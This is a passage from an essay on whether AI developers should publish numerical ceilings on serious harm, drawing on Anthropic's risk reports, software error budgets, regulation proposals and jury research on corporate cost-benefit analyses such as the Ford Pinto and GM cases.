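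Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI progress at double its earlier pace. This measures capability rather than harm, but the company chose the number in advance. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

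In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

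The episode is good evidence that a number helps outsiders check a developer's claims. METR could identify exactly what was misleading about "not yet by a factor of 2", which would have been much harder if Anthropic had only called the acceleration "moderate". But the number may also have encouraged the misleading wording, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only if the threshold is 2.

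Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but a limit that a company can revise between reports offers weak protection against rationalising.

### Error budgets

Software engineers have a well-developed system for acting on a breach. Many online services have an "error budget", an agreed number of failures that a service may have before its engineers must stop releasing new features. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains how to calculate it from the share of requests that the service is supposed to answer successfully:

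error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests

If the service handles 2.5 million requests a day and its target is 99.99% success, 250 requests a day can fail. Monitoring software counts the failures. The team can keep releasing features until the allowed failures are used up, and then it pauses releases and works on reliability.

Before Google had error budgets, developers who wanted to release quickly argued with engineers who wanted a stable service, and the outcome could depend on who negotiated better. With a budget, developers themselves push for more testing when the budget is nearly used up, because exceeding it would delay their launch.

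A good policy settles most decisions in advance. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood 2018) sets out such a policy for an online game. If the game exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team halts every release except urgent fixes and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

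A ceiling of 100 serious harms a week would give the invented chatbot a budget of 1,300 a quarter. Suppose it causes 90 a week for six weeks, and then a new model raises the rate to 160. The remaining 760 would last less than five weeks, so the budget would run out in week 11. A developer tracking the budget could see the problem much earlier and withdraw the model.

Serious harm differs from a failed request in ways that limit the comparison. Monitoring software detects a failed request within seconds, but a developer may take months to learn of a death. Google's *Introduction* to the method calls 100% the wrong target for "basically everything", but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. It argues that users can't tell a perfect website from one that works 99.999% of the time, because their own internet connections fail more often than that. This argument doesn't apply to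 a death, which the person's family would notice.

Google also tries not to exceed its reliability targets by much, because extra reliability slows down new features. An AI developer should not treat its ceiling on harm this way. Under the stricter kind of commitment, it has to keep reducing harm even when it is well below the ceiling. It could adopt Google's rule for stopping without treating the unused budget as permission to cause more harm.

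Even for websites, missing a reliability target doesn't always stop releases. McCoy and Forsgren (2020) surveyed people who work on online services for *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*. Among those with reliability targets, 90% took some action after missing one, but 55% took only internal action, and most did not review their targets regularly. In an example from Google Cloud, an outage pushes a service over its 30-day error budget, but the engineers can carry on with releases if they judge that this kind of problem is rare enough or adequately fixed, because the policy "errs on the side of development velocity". Teams that have trouble launching features may also loosen the target.

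The system depends on somebody having the authority to stop a launch. At Google, that authority comes from senior management. An AI company's senior managers have the most to lose from withdrawing its main product, so somebody outside the company needs the power to enforce a limit on harm.

### Where safety effort goes

Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, could help a developer compare different dangers. Koessler and colleagues note that companies may unintentionally set capability thresholds for different dangers at different levels of risk. A company might then work hard to reduce a danger that would kill 10 people a year while neglecting one that would kill 1,000.

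Suppose a chatbot causes 80 serious harms a week through bad replies to people in crisis and 5 through bad advice about medicines. The developer has one spare team of engineers, who could halve either number. They would prevent 40 harms a week by improving the crisis replies, or 2.5 by improving the advice about medicines.

But the developer needs only the estimates to see this, and Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating risks would bring the same benefit without a threshold. A threshold could even make things worse. If the developer had a separate ceiling of 4 harms a week for advice about medicines, it would have to assign the engineers to that advice and leave the 40 harms unprevented. This part of the argument therefore gives developers a reason to measure harm but little reason to promise a maximum.

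### Inform or determine

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is scattered. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. AI also has too many uses for any company to answer for every consequence, so a regulator would have to specify which effects count.

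One proposed partial remedy for suspiciously low company estimates is that a regulator could require the company to break a risk into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone come up with a weapon, another how much it helps them acquire the ingredients, and so on through to its release. Each assessor would estimate only one part, which makes it harder to steer the total towards a convenient answer.

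On this advice, crossing a threshold would lead to a closer look instead of an automatic ban. The company might have to let outsiders run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Experts seem to agree. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 of them to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that companies should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold scored 1.49, one of the highest ratings in the survey, while a strict rule against deploying such a system scored 0.

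The advice makes sense for engineered pandemics, where any estimate of the risk is a guess based on other guesses. It is less convincing for harms that have already happened. If reviewers find that a chatbot probably caused 2,000 serious harms in a quarter, against a ceiling of 1,300, the developer can question their judgement of individual cases, but it can't dismiss the total as speculation. Letting the developer treat the breach as one consideration among many would allow the rationalising that the ceiling was supposed to prevent. A reasonable compromise is a default response that the developer must carry out unless somebody outside the company agrees to waive it.

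### How well companies keep their promises

AI companies have a mixed record on voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A low score may therefore mean that a company broke its promise or just that its promise can't be verified, and the public can't tell which.

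Companies can also choose the least restrictive way to keep a promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The text allowed them to define these thresholds by what a model can do instead of by how much risk it poses. Many later published safety frameworks, but none of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined stated the company's risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm.

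Anthropic's commitment to pause was more demanding, since it applied even if competitors carried on. When Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". That may be true, but Anthropic could have predicted this just as well when it made the promise. xAI abandoned its numerical limits within a year. Two companies are a small sample, but they suggest that a voluntary limit may last only until it becomes a burden.

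Putting the promise in writing still had some value, because everyone could see that Anthropic had withdrawn it, and the company had to explain why. If it had only promised to "take safety seriously", it could have made the same change without anyone noticing.

### Who should set the number

Schuett and colleagues also asked who should set thresholds for advanced AI.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
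|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement that companies should set thresholds alone was the least popular of the 98 in the survey. The experts' main worry was probably conflicts of interest, since the statement that these can influence how thresholds are set received the second-highest rating. Many of the experts belonged to a network that advises governments through the OECD, which may have inclined them to favor panels. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

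A developer knows its product best and could publish a ceiling on serious harm immediately, but it profits from a lax ceiling and can change it at will. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe Google's announcement that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. They welcome the disclosure but call it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

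A regulator has a better claim than a developer to decide how much risk the public should bear, and it can enforce its decision. It would need access to the developer's data and enough expertise to check the developer's estimates. Regulators may not choose sensible limits, either. According to Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people varies by country and industry, from 1 in a million in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The deaths are unlikely to be 100,000 times worse in one case than in the other, so much of the difference probably comes from history and local politics.

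A public process, such as a consultation or a citizens' panel, is best suited to questions of value. Members of the public can judge whether a chatbot's help with homework is worth a certain number of psychiatric crises, or whether teenagers deserve more protection than adults, but they can't easily check a developer's count of those crises. The experts in the survey wanted input from the public, but rated it lower (0.66) than input from academic institutions (1.43) or AI companies (1.12).

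The developer could supply the data, a public process could weigh the harms against the benefits, and a regulator could set the maximum acceptable rate and publish its reasons. Britain set its nuclear risk limits in roughly this way, except that the Health and Safety Executive published its figures before asking for comments.

The United States has no regulator that could do this for general-purpose AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third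 parties. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. To block a model for being too dangerous, a regulator has to decide how much danger is too much, so under any of these bills companies would no longer set the tolerance entirely on their own.

Developers would still try to influence the answer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that resembled the FRONTIER Act but had some tougher provisions and some softer ones. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

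### What would make a commitment binding

A ceiling needs outside measurement, and what evaluators can see and disclose matters a great deal. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

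That excuse would be much weaker for a count of serious harms. Knowing that a chatbot had injured 1,300 people last quarter wouldn't help a rival build a better model. To protect the victims' privacy, the developer could publish only totals and give the individual cases to the auditor.

Auditors also need to inspect the systems themselves. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this. But any risk estimate that assumed the filters were on would have been wrong, and a reviewer who read only the company's documents might never have known.

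The developer should decide in advance how it will respond to a breach, and the response should allow for chance variation in the count. If the chatbot's true rate were exactly 1,300 serious harms a quarter, the count would exceed 1,300 about half the time and 1,360 only about 5% of the time. The developer could promise to publish an investigation if the count is above 1,300, and to switch off the feature responsible if it is above 1,360. Somebody outside the company should decide when the feature can come back.

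A ceiling that falls over time would let outsiders check that the developer keeps reducing harm. Suppose a developer with 1 billion weekly users starts with a ceiling of one serious harm per 10 million user-weeks, and the ceiling falls by 15% a year. After five years it would be less than half as high, and even if the number of users had doubled, the total allowed would have fallen from 100 a week to 89. The schedule should be fixed at the start, because if a regulator instead lowered the ceiling to whatever rate the developer had just achieved, the developer would have a reason to improve slowly, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

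Victims should receive compensation even when the developer is below its ceiling. Otherwise the developer could injure people up to the ceiling without paying for it. A no-fault fund like the one for vaccines could compensate victims, but its payments would be too low to deter the developer from exceeding the ceiling. Deterrence would require a separate penalty based on the value of a statistical life. If the ceiling were 1,300 deaths a quarter and the developer caused 1,500, it would owe 200 × $14.2 million, or $2.84 billion. California's maximum fine for violating a safety framework is only $1 million.

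Few developers would do all of this voluntarily. A law or a regulator's licence could require it of every company at once, which would also address Kaplan's complaint about competitors.

### Publishing measured rates alone

A developer could instead publish its audited harm rate every quarter without committing to an acceptable rate, as Waymo does with its crashes. Journalists and regulators would then notice if the rate doubled.

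Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether publication alone makes people safer. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. A 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

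Publishing a harm rate can also lead developers to improve the figure without reducing harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. A chatbot developer could likewise improve its figures by making its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone in distress. A ceiling would create the same temptation, perhaps a stronger one. In either case, the auditor should also check what happens to the people the chatbot turns away.

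A ceiling also obliges the developer to act if the rate of serious harm exceeds it. Without one, a developer whose rate had doubled could express regret and keep selling the product. Users might leave, but they may have no safer chatbot to switch to, and bystanders harmed by the product can't respond by leaving because they were never customers.

It works best to publish audited rates first and set a ceiling later. A ceiling set today would be either a guess or so high that every developer would meet it. A year or two of audited rates from several companies would give a regulator a baseline, much as the record of older heart valves did for the FDA. During those years, developers would have a reason to exaggerate the harm they cause in order to get a looser ceiling, but their customers would see the exaggerated figures.

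## The argument that a stated rate corrodes accountability

A published ceiling improves accountability only if people respond to it sensibly, and they might not. Juries and customers might punish a developer for having counted the deaths, which would discourage other developers from counting them. The developer might also treat the ceiling as an allowance and stop worrying about harm below it.

### Punishing a company for doing the sums

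Punitive damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation, as a punishment and a deterrent. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested whether jurors award higher punitive damages against a company that has weighed the cost of a safety feature against the lives it would save. The participants, 489 American adults eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million or $400 a car, but had chosen not to. The victims' families had already won $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design.

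Each person read one version of the story, and the versions differed mainly in how the company had reached its decision. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up study with 206 people, which Viscusi (2002) reported in *Punitive Damages*.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the compensation | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
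| Valued each life at $3 million, the road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: did an analysis but never used it | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: explained what its analyses were for | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors gave the heaviest punishment to the company that put the highest value on its customers' lives, $3 million, a figure it took from the government. Viscusi suspects that this figure acted as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to show that the company cared too little about safety had to name a larger sum.

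Jurors in the last row were told that similar analyses had led the company to strengthen its doors and add stability controls, and that it had rejected this change in favour of others that might save more lives for less money. With that explanation, the median award fell back to the level for a company that had done no analysis. The drop in support from 85% to 76% is less certain because, with about 100 people in each group, it could be due to chance.

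Refusing to calculate would have made the typical award smaller, but it would not have protected the company from punishment, since 85% of jurors wanted to punish it anyway.

Jurors learned at the trial about calculations that the carmaker in the story had made in private. A developer that publishes the rate of harm it will tolerate has no such secret for a lawyer to expose, which might make jurors more lenient. But people were angry at Waymo's co-chief executive for publicly predicting that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, which suggests that openness is not enough to prevent anger.

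### How far to trust the experiment

Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, points out that the effect of the analysis on awards narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The tenfold jump in the median, from $1 million to $10 million, also exaggerates the effect. The geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of a few enormous awards, was only one and a half times as high. People tend to pick round numbers, so a modest change in opinion could have moved the median that far.

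Some versions of the story also let jurors read "costs" as only lost profits, though a safety feature can cost customers money or use up resources that could make customers safer in other ways. Because the story involved a car company, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis, it may have reminded jurors of the Ford Pinto. Despite these criticisms, Feigenson finds the jurors' judgments hard to justify.

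The experiment belongs to a larger series on punitive damages, much of it funded by Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, objects that the studies gave jurors very short case summaries that favoured the victims and included little or nothing from the defence. Real punitive awards are also rare. Florida's state courts made about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and product liability accounted for about 7% of them, or fewer than two a year.

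The participants in Viscusi's experiment decided alone, without discussing the case. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticizes a related study of a railway for the same reason, and argues that discussion might correct some of the jurors' biases. Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, called this critique of their work "confusing and incorrect". But discussion could also make the outcome worse. In another experiment in the series, 27% of the mock juries that awarded damages chose a sum at least as large as their harshest member had wanted before the discussion.

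The carmaker's decision was also probably wrong. The safer design cost $4 million per death prevented, which looked too expensive against the regulator's figure of $3 million. But Viscusi puts the typical estimate of the value of a statistical life in the same period at about $7 million. On that figure, the company should have changed the design, and the jurors who thought it had undervalued its customers were right. They still had no good reason to be harsher on the company that used $3 million than on the one that used $800,000.

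### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a car hit a stopped Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. Its driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, was severely burned. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

The case is famous mainly for a memo that the magazine Mother Jones had publicised the year before. In it, Ford's engineers compared the costs and benefits of a change that would reduce fires:

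benefits = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

costs = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed that much of the Pinto legend was wrong. According to the legend, Ford calculated that paying victims would be cheaper than fixing the car, and so left it unfixed. The memo was about fires in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered vehicles from every manufacturer. Ford wrote it in 1973, when the Pinto was already on sale, to persuade the road safety regulator not to adopt a new rule. Schwartz traced the $200,000 to the regulator's own estimate of what a road death cost society, whereas Viscusi writes that it came from typical court awards. The Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although its record on fires after rear-end collisions was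 worse than average.

Even with these corrections, the jury had a good reason to punish Ford that did not depend on the memo. The appeals court that upheld the reduced award described evidence that Ford knew from crash tests how vulnerable the fuel tank was, could have protected it cheaply, and put off doing so to save money.

Most people still mainly remember the memo. It was written for a regulator and used the regulator's own value for a life, yet it became the standard proof of corporate callousness, which gives AI developers reason to worry. A stated tolerance would be even easier to misrepresent, because a headline has room for "100 serious harms a week" but not for the definition of serious harm, the number of users or the promise to keep reducing the rate.

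### The $4.8 billion verdict against General Motors

In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer, estimated what preventing deaths in fuel fires would be worth to General Motors (GM). He valued a life at $200,000 and arrived at $2.40 for each car already on the road and $2.20 for each new one. He warned in his memo that a human fatality was "really beyond value, subjectively".

The memo resurfaced in a trial in Los Angeles in 1999. A speeding drunk driver had hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and Anderson, her four children and a family friend were badly burned. Their lawyers argued that GM could have prevented the burns by moving the fuel tank farther from the bumper, for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the punitive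 damages to about $1.1 billion.

The change failed a cost-benefit test only because GM's value for a life was so low. Viscusi's reconstruction assumes 55 deaths among 5 million new cars:

benefit per car = deaths prevented × value of a life ÷ number of cars

GM's value: 55 × $200,000 ÷ 5 million = $2.20

VSL of $7 million: 55 × $7 million ÷ 5 million = $77

At $77 a car, the benefit is about nine times the cost. This overstates the benefit, because the $7 million is in 2000 prices and Ivey was writing in 1973. Prices roughly quadrupled between those years, so the comparable VSL would be about $1.8 million and the benefit about $20 a car, still more than twice the $8.59 cost. The calculation also assumes that moving the tank would have prevented all 55 deaths, but at $1.8 million each, preventing 24 would have been enough to justify the cost.

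GM's mistake was therefore to put too low a price on a life. With a sensible price, the same calculation would have shown that moving the tank was worth the cost. The juror who objected to being treated as a number was better off with a company that priced lives sensibly than with one that didn't price them at all.

### Whether companies stopped counting

Viscusi believes that verdicts like these led carmakers to give up systematic safety analysis. His evidence comes from GM's handling of its faulty ignition switches, which it recalled in 2014 after years of inaction. Viscusi found no mention of any economic analysis of safety, for the switch or anything else, in the 315-page report GM commissioned on what had gone wrong. GM had told its staff to avoid the word "defect". Employees described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed something should be done but knew nobody would do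 it.

A cost-benefit analysis would have favoured an early recall. GM linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch. At the value of a statistical life used at the time, $9.1 million, preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, and the recall cost about $100 million. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, and preventing that many deaths was worth $455 million.

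Viscusi admits that the causal link between lawsuits and GM's culture "is not known". GM's lawyers had reason to fear any written discussion of a defect, whether or not it put a price on a life, so the silence may have had little to do with cost-benefit analysis. Employees may also have kept quiet because delivering bad news hurt their careers. Companies often paid much less than the headlines suggested. Judges cut the Pinto and Malibu awards, and a Texas court overturned a punitive award against Ford over a seat belt. Still, a manager deciding whether to commission a study may remember the $4.8 billion award better than its later reduction.

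AI developers have a similar incentive not to investigate deaths linked to their chatbots, because an investigation produces documents that the victims' families can use in court. The best reply is to require every developer by law to count serious harms. Then no developer could protect itself by staying ignorant, and jurors couldn't treat a count as a sign that the company was unusually cold.

### A safe harbour for risk analysis

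Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour, a rule that would give a company some protection from liability if it followed the procedures that US agencies use for their own regulations and adopted the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL). If the company's analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present the analysis in its defence, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it separately. If the analysis showed that the feature was worthwhile but the company left it out, the analysis would have no protection.

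This gives a company a good reason to use a realistic value for a life, but also a reason to underestimate what a safeguard would achieve. The hypothetical developer that ought to hire crisis staff, for example, could halve its estimate of the deaths they would prevent, which would push the cost per death prevented above the VSL. It could then cite its own analysis to defend not hiring them.

Viscusi suggests that a stronger version could have the Department of Transportation review and approve the analyses, which would make this kind of manipulation harder. The United States has no equivalent agency for general-purpose AI. Until it has one, a narrower rule would be safer. Both sides could show the jury the analysis and dispute its quality, but the victim's lawyers could not argue that analysing the risk was callous in itself. This would follow Viscusi's principle that liability should depend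 on what a company decided, not on whether it analysed the risk.

A rule about evidence can keep an internal memo out of a trial, but it can't make jurors forget a ceiling they read about in the news. It also doesn't stop customers from paying a premium for products that seem risk-free. Requiring every developer to publish a ceiling would help with both problems, because no company would stand out for having one.

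### Is the outrage a mistake?

Cass Sunstein thinks that people who condemn companies for cost-benefit analysis are misapplying a good rule. Rachlinski (2008) explains in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* that, on Sunstein's view, people try to avoid decisions they know will kill someone. This usually works well, but it leads them to condemn anyone who makes indirect deaths visible, including someone trying to minimize deaths. Sunstein calls this the "cold-heart heuristic".

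Suppose one company knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and another knows that each of its ten million customers has a one in a million chance of dying. The risk is the same, but Sunstein predicted, though he did not test, that people would punish the first company more. If he is right, a developer has a further reason to publish its ceiling as a tiny risk per user rather than as a yearly total.

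The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a related reaction to what he calls taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a life, against money. In one experiment, people read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant and saving the hospital $1 million. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who chose to save the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of an administrator who took longer.

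This may explain why jurors in Viscusi's sequel were more lenient when the company explained its reasoning. The company mentioned other changes that could save more lives for less money, so it seemed to be weighing lives more against other lives than against money. An AI developer could truthfully describe some of its decisions this way. For example, a stricter filter might stop a chatbot from encouraging some suicidal users to kill themselves, but also from helping other suicidal users. But if the developer rejected a safeguard to protect its profits, the same explanation would be deceptive.

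Others think the outrage is a response to a real wrong. Lempert argues that punitive damages exist to punish immoral conduct more than to manage risk, so jurors can be expected to ignore the economics. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubts that hindsight explains Viscusi's results, because everyone in the experiment knew the deaths had happened and only the company's reasoning varied. He suggests there may be a deeper conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame.

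Some evidence suggests that people hold these retributive ideas on reflection, not just out of confusion. In a study Feigenson describes, University of Chicago law students read about a judge who cancelled a punitive award because full compensation was already enough to deter the company. Most disagreed with the judge, although their law school is known for economic reasoning. Sunstein (2025), in *The Outrage Heuristic*, likewise calls people "intuitive retributivists" and concludes that they make serious errors "from the utilitarian point of view". Someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve punishment, whatever the consequences, does not have to accept that standard.

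But even a retributivist has to say what the company did wrong. Anger is appropriate if the company set too low a dollar value on lives, as GM did, or kept money it should have spent on safety. These are faults in the decision, and the company would deserve the same anger if it had decided on a hunch. In Viscusi's experiment, the company turned down the same design change in every version, so the larger awards must have been a response to the analysis.

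The best defence of those jurors is that it is worse to ignore a known danger. The law often treats a person who knowingly causes harm more severely than one who is careless. But the company that did no analysis also suspected some risk, and decided without checking that it was small. Someone who avoids finding out whether a product is deadly is hardly less to blame than someone who finds out.

### When a limit becomes an allowance

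The other worry is that a ceiling will make the developer itself care less about preventing harm. People who make this argument often cite a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who in 1998 observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind when parents were late to collect their children. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those centres but did not rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, late arrivals stayed at the higher level.

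A common interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. A stated rate of harm could have the same effect. An engineer who learns that a feature contributes to three deaths a week might insist on fixing it, but if the company has a ceiling of 100 serious harms a week and is causing 60, a manager can answer that the company is well within its limit. Meta's threshold for banning fraudulent advertisers had a similar effect.

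Only six centres in the study introduced a fine, and it was tiny. Nobody measured guilt, so the parents may have changed their behaviour simply because they learned that they faced nothing worse than a $3 charge. Small charges can also work well. After England introduced a 5p charge for plastic bags in 2015, bag use at large supermarkets fell by more than 80%.

Parents who were fined paid for each late arrival, whereas a developer that stays under its ceiling pays nothing for the harm it causes unless it also has to compensate its victims. Without that requirement, a ceiling is in that respect more likely than a fine to work as a licence.

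Being open about a problem can have a similar effect. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested values about 20% higher than when they kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. A developer might likewise feel entitled to cause harms it had announced. But Loewenstein and Sunita Sah later found that when advisers could choose to avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it made them more likely to avoid it. A developer can choose to reduce its harm rate, so its position is closer to that of the advisers in the later study.

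A developer can best guard against complacency by ignoring the ceiling when deciding on individual safeguards. It should compare each safeguard's cost with the VSL in the same way whether its product is causing 60 harms a week or 99. It should use the ceiling only to decide when the product has become too dangerous to leave as it is. A manager who cites the ceiling as a reason to reject a worthwhile safeguard has then broken the company's rule, and an auditor can check for that in the records of rejected safeguards.

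The objection also assumes that a developer without a stated limit would aim for a lower rate of harm than one with a limit. Some might, because their staff would be horrified by every death. But at a company under commercial pressure, having no limit can also mean that no number of deaths is high enough to stop a launch.

### Gaming the number

Once a company has to keep its rate of harm below a stated number, its employees have a reason to lower the reported rate without making the product safer. For example, in the 2000s the government required English emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours, and a large share of patients left in the last few minutes before the deadline. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had altered some of their recorded times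 to meet the target.

Yet the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that patients whose treatment it sped up were about 14% less likely to die within 30 days. Hospitals clearly aimed for the deadline, but many met it by treating people sooner. Gaming is therefore a drawback to weigh against a target's benefits, and it doesn't show that the target has failed.

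A developer with a ceiling of 1,300 serious harms a quarter would have subtler options than falsifying times. If the ceiling covers harms that the chatbot "probably caused", reviewers could move doubtful cases into "possibly caused". An auditor can look for this by tracking both categories. If "probable" harms fell by 100 in a quarter and "possible" ones rose by 100, the auditor should reread those cases.

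Results that are too regular are another warning sign. If the true average were 1,300, chance would typically move the quarterly count by about 36 in either direction. Four consecutive quarters at 1,296, 1,299, 1,297 and 1,298 would suggest that somebody had counted until the total came close to the limit and then stopped. Such checks will miss some manipulation, particularly if the developer controls which cases reach the reviewers. This is another reason for the auditor to draw its own sample.

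### The duty to each victim

A ceiling could also weaken the legal duty a developer owes to each person. Negligence depends on the precautions a company took, so a developer that omits a cheap filter can wrong a particular teenager even if its rate of harm is well below the ceiling. Similarly, a driver who hits a child while looking at a phone is at fault even when driving under the speed limit.

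American courts are unlikely to let a company set its own standard of care. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost barges in a storm after their owners failed to provide working radios, which would have warned the crews. Few tugs had radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Since even industry-wide practice is not a complete defence, a rate that one developer chose for itself should not be one either.

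The danger is greater when a government endorses the number. The Texas court overturned the award against Ford over its seat belts because the regulator had found similar parts acceptable. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device's design if the FDA has given the device its strictest form of approval. A regulator that set a ceiling for AI could unintentionally give developers the same protection. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating in the law that staying below the ceiling is no defence against a claim by someone who was harmed.

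Under that rule, a developer that published a voluntary ceiling would get no protection in court for staying below it, but exceeding it would give victims strong evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against publishing any number. The law could be made fairer by also forbidding victims' lawyers to argue that stating a ceiling showed contempt for life. The trial could then concentrate on what the developer knew and which precautions it failed to take.
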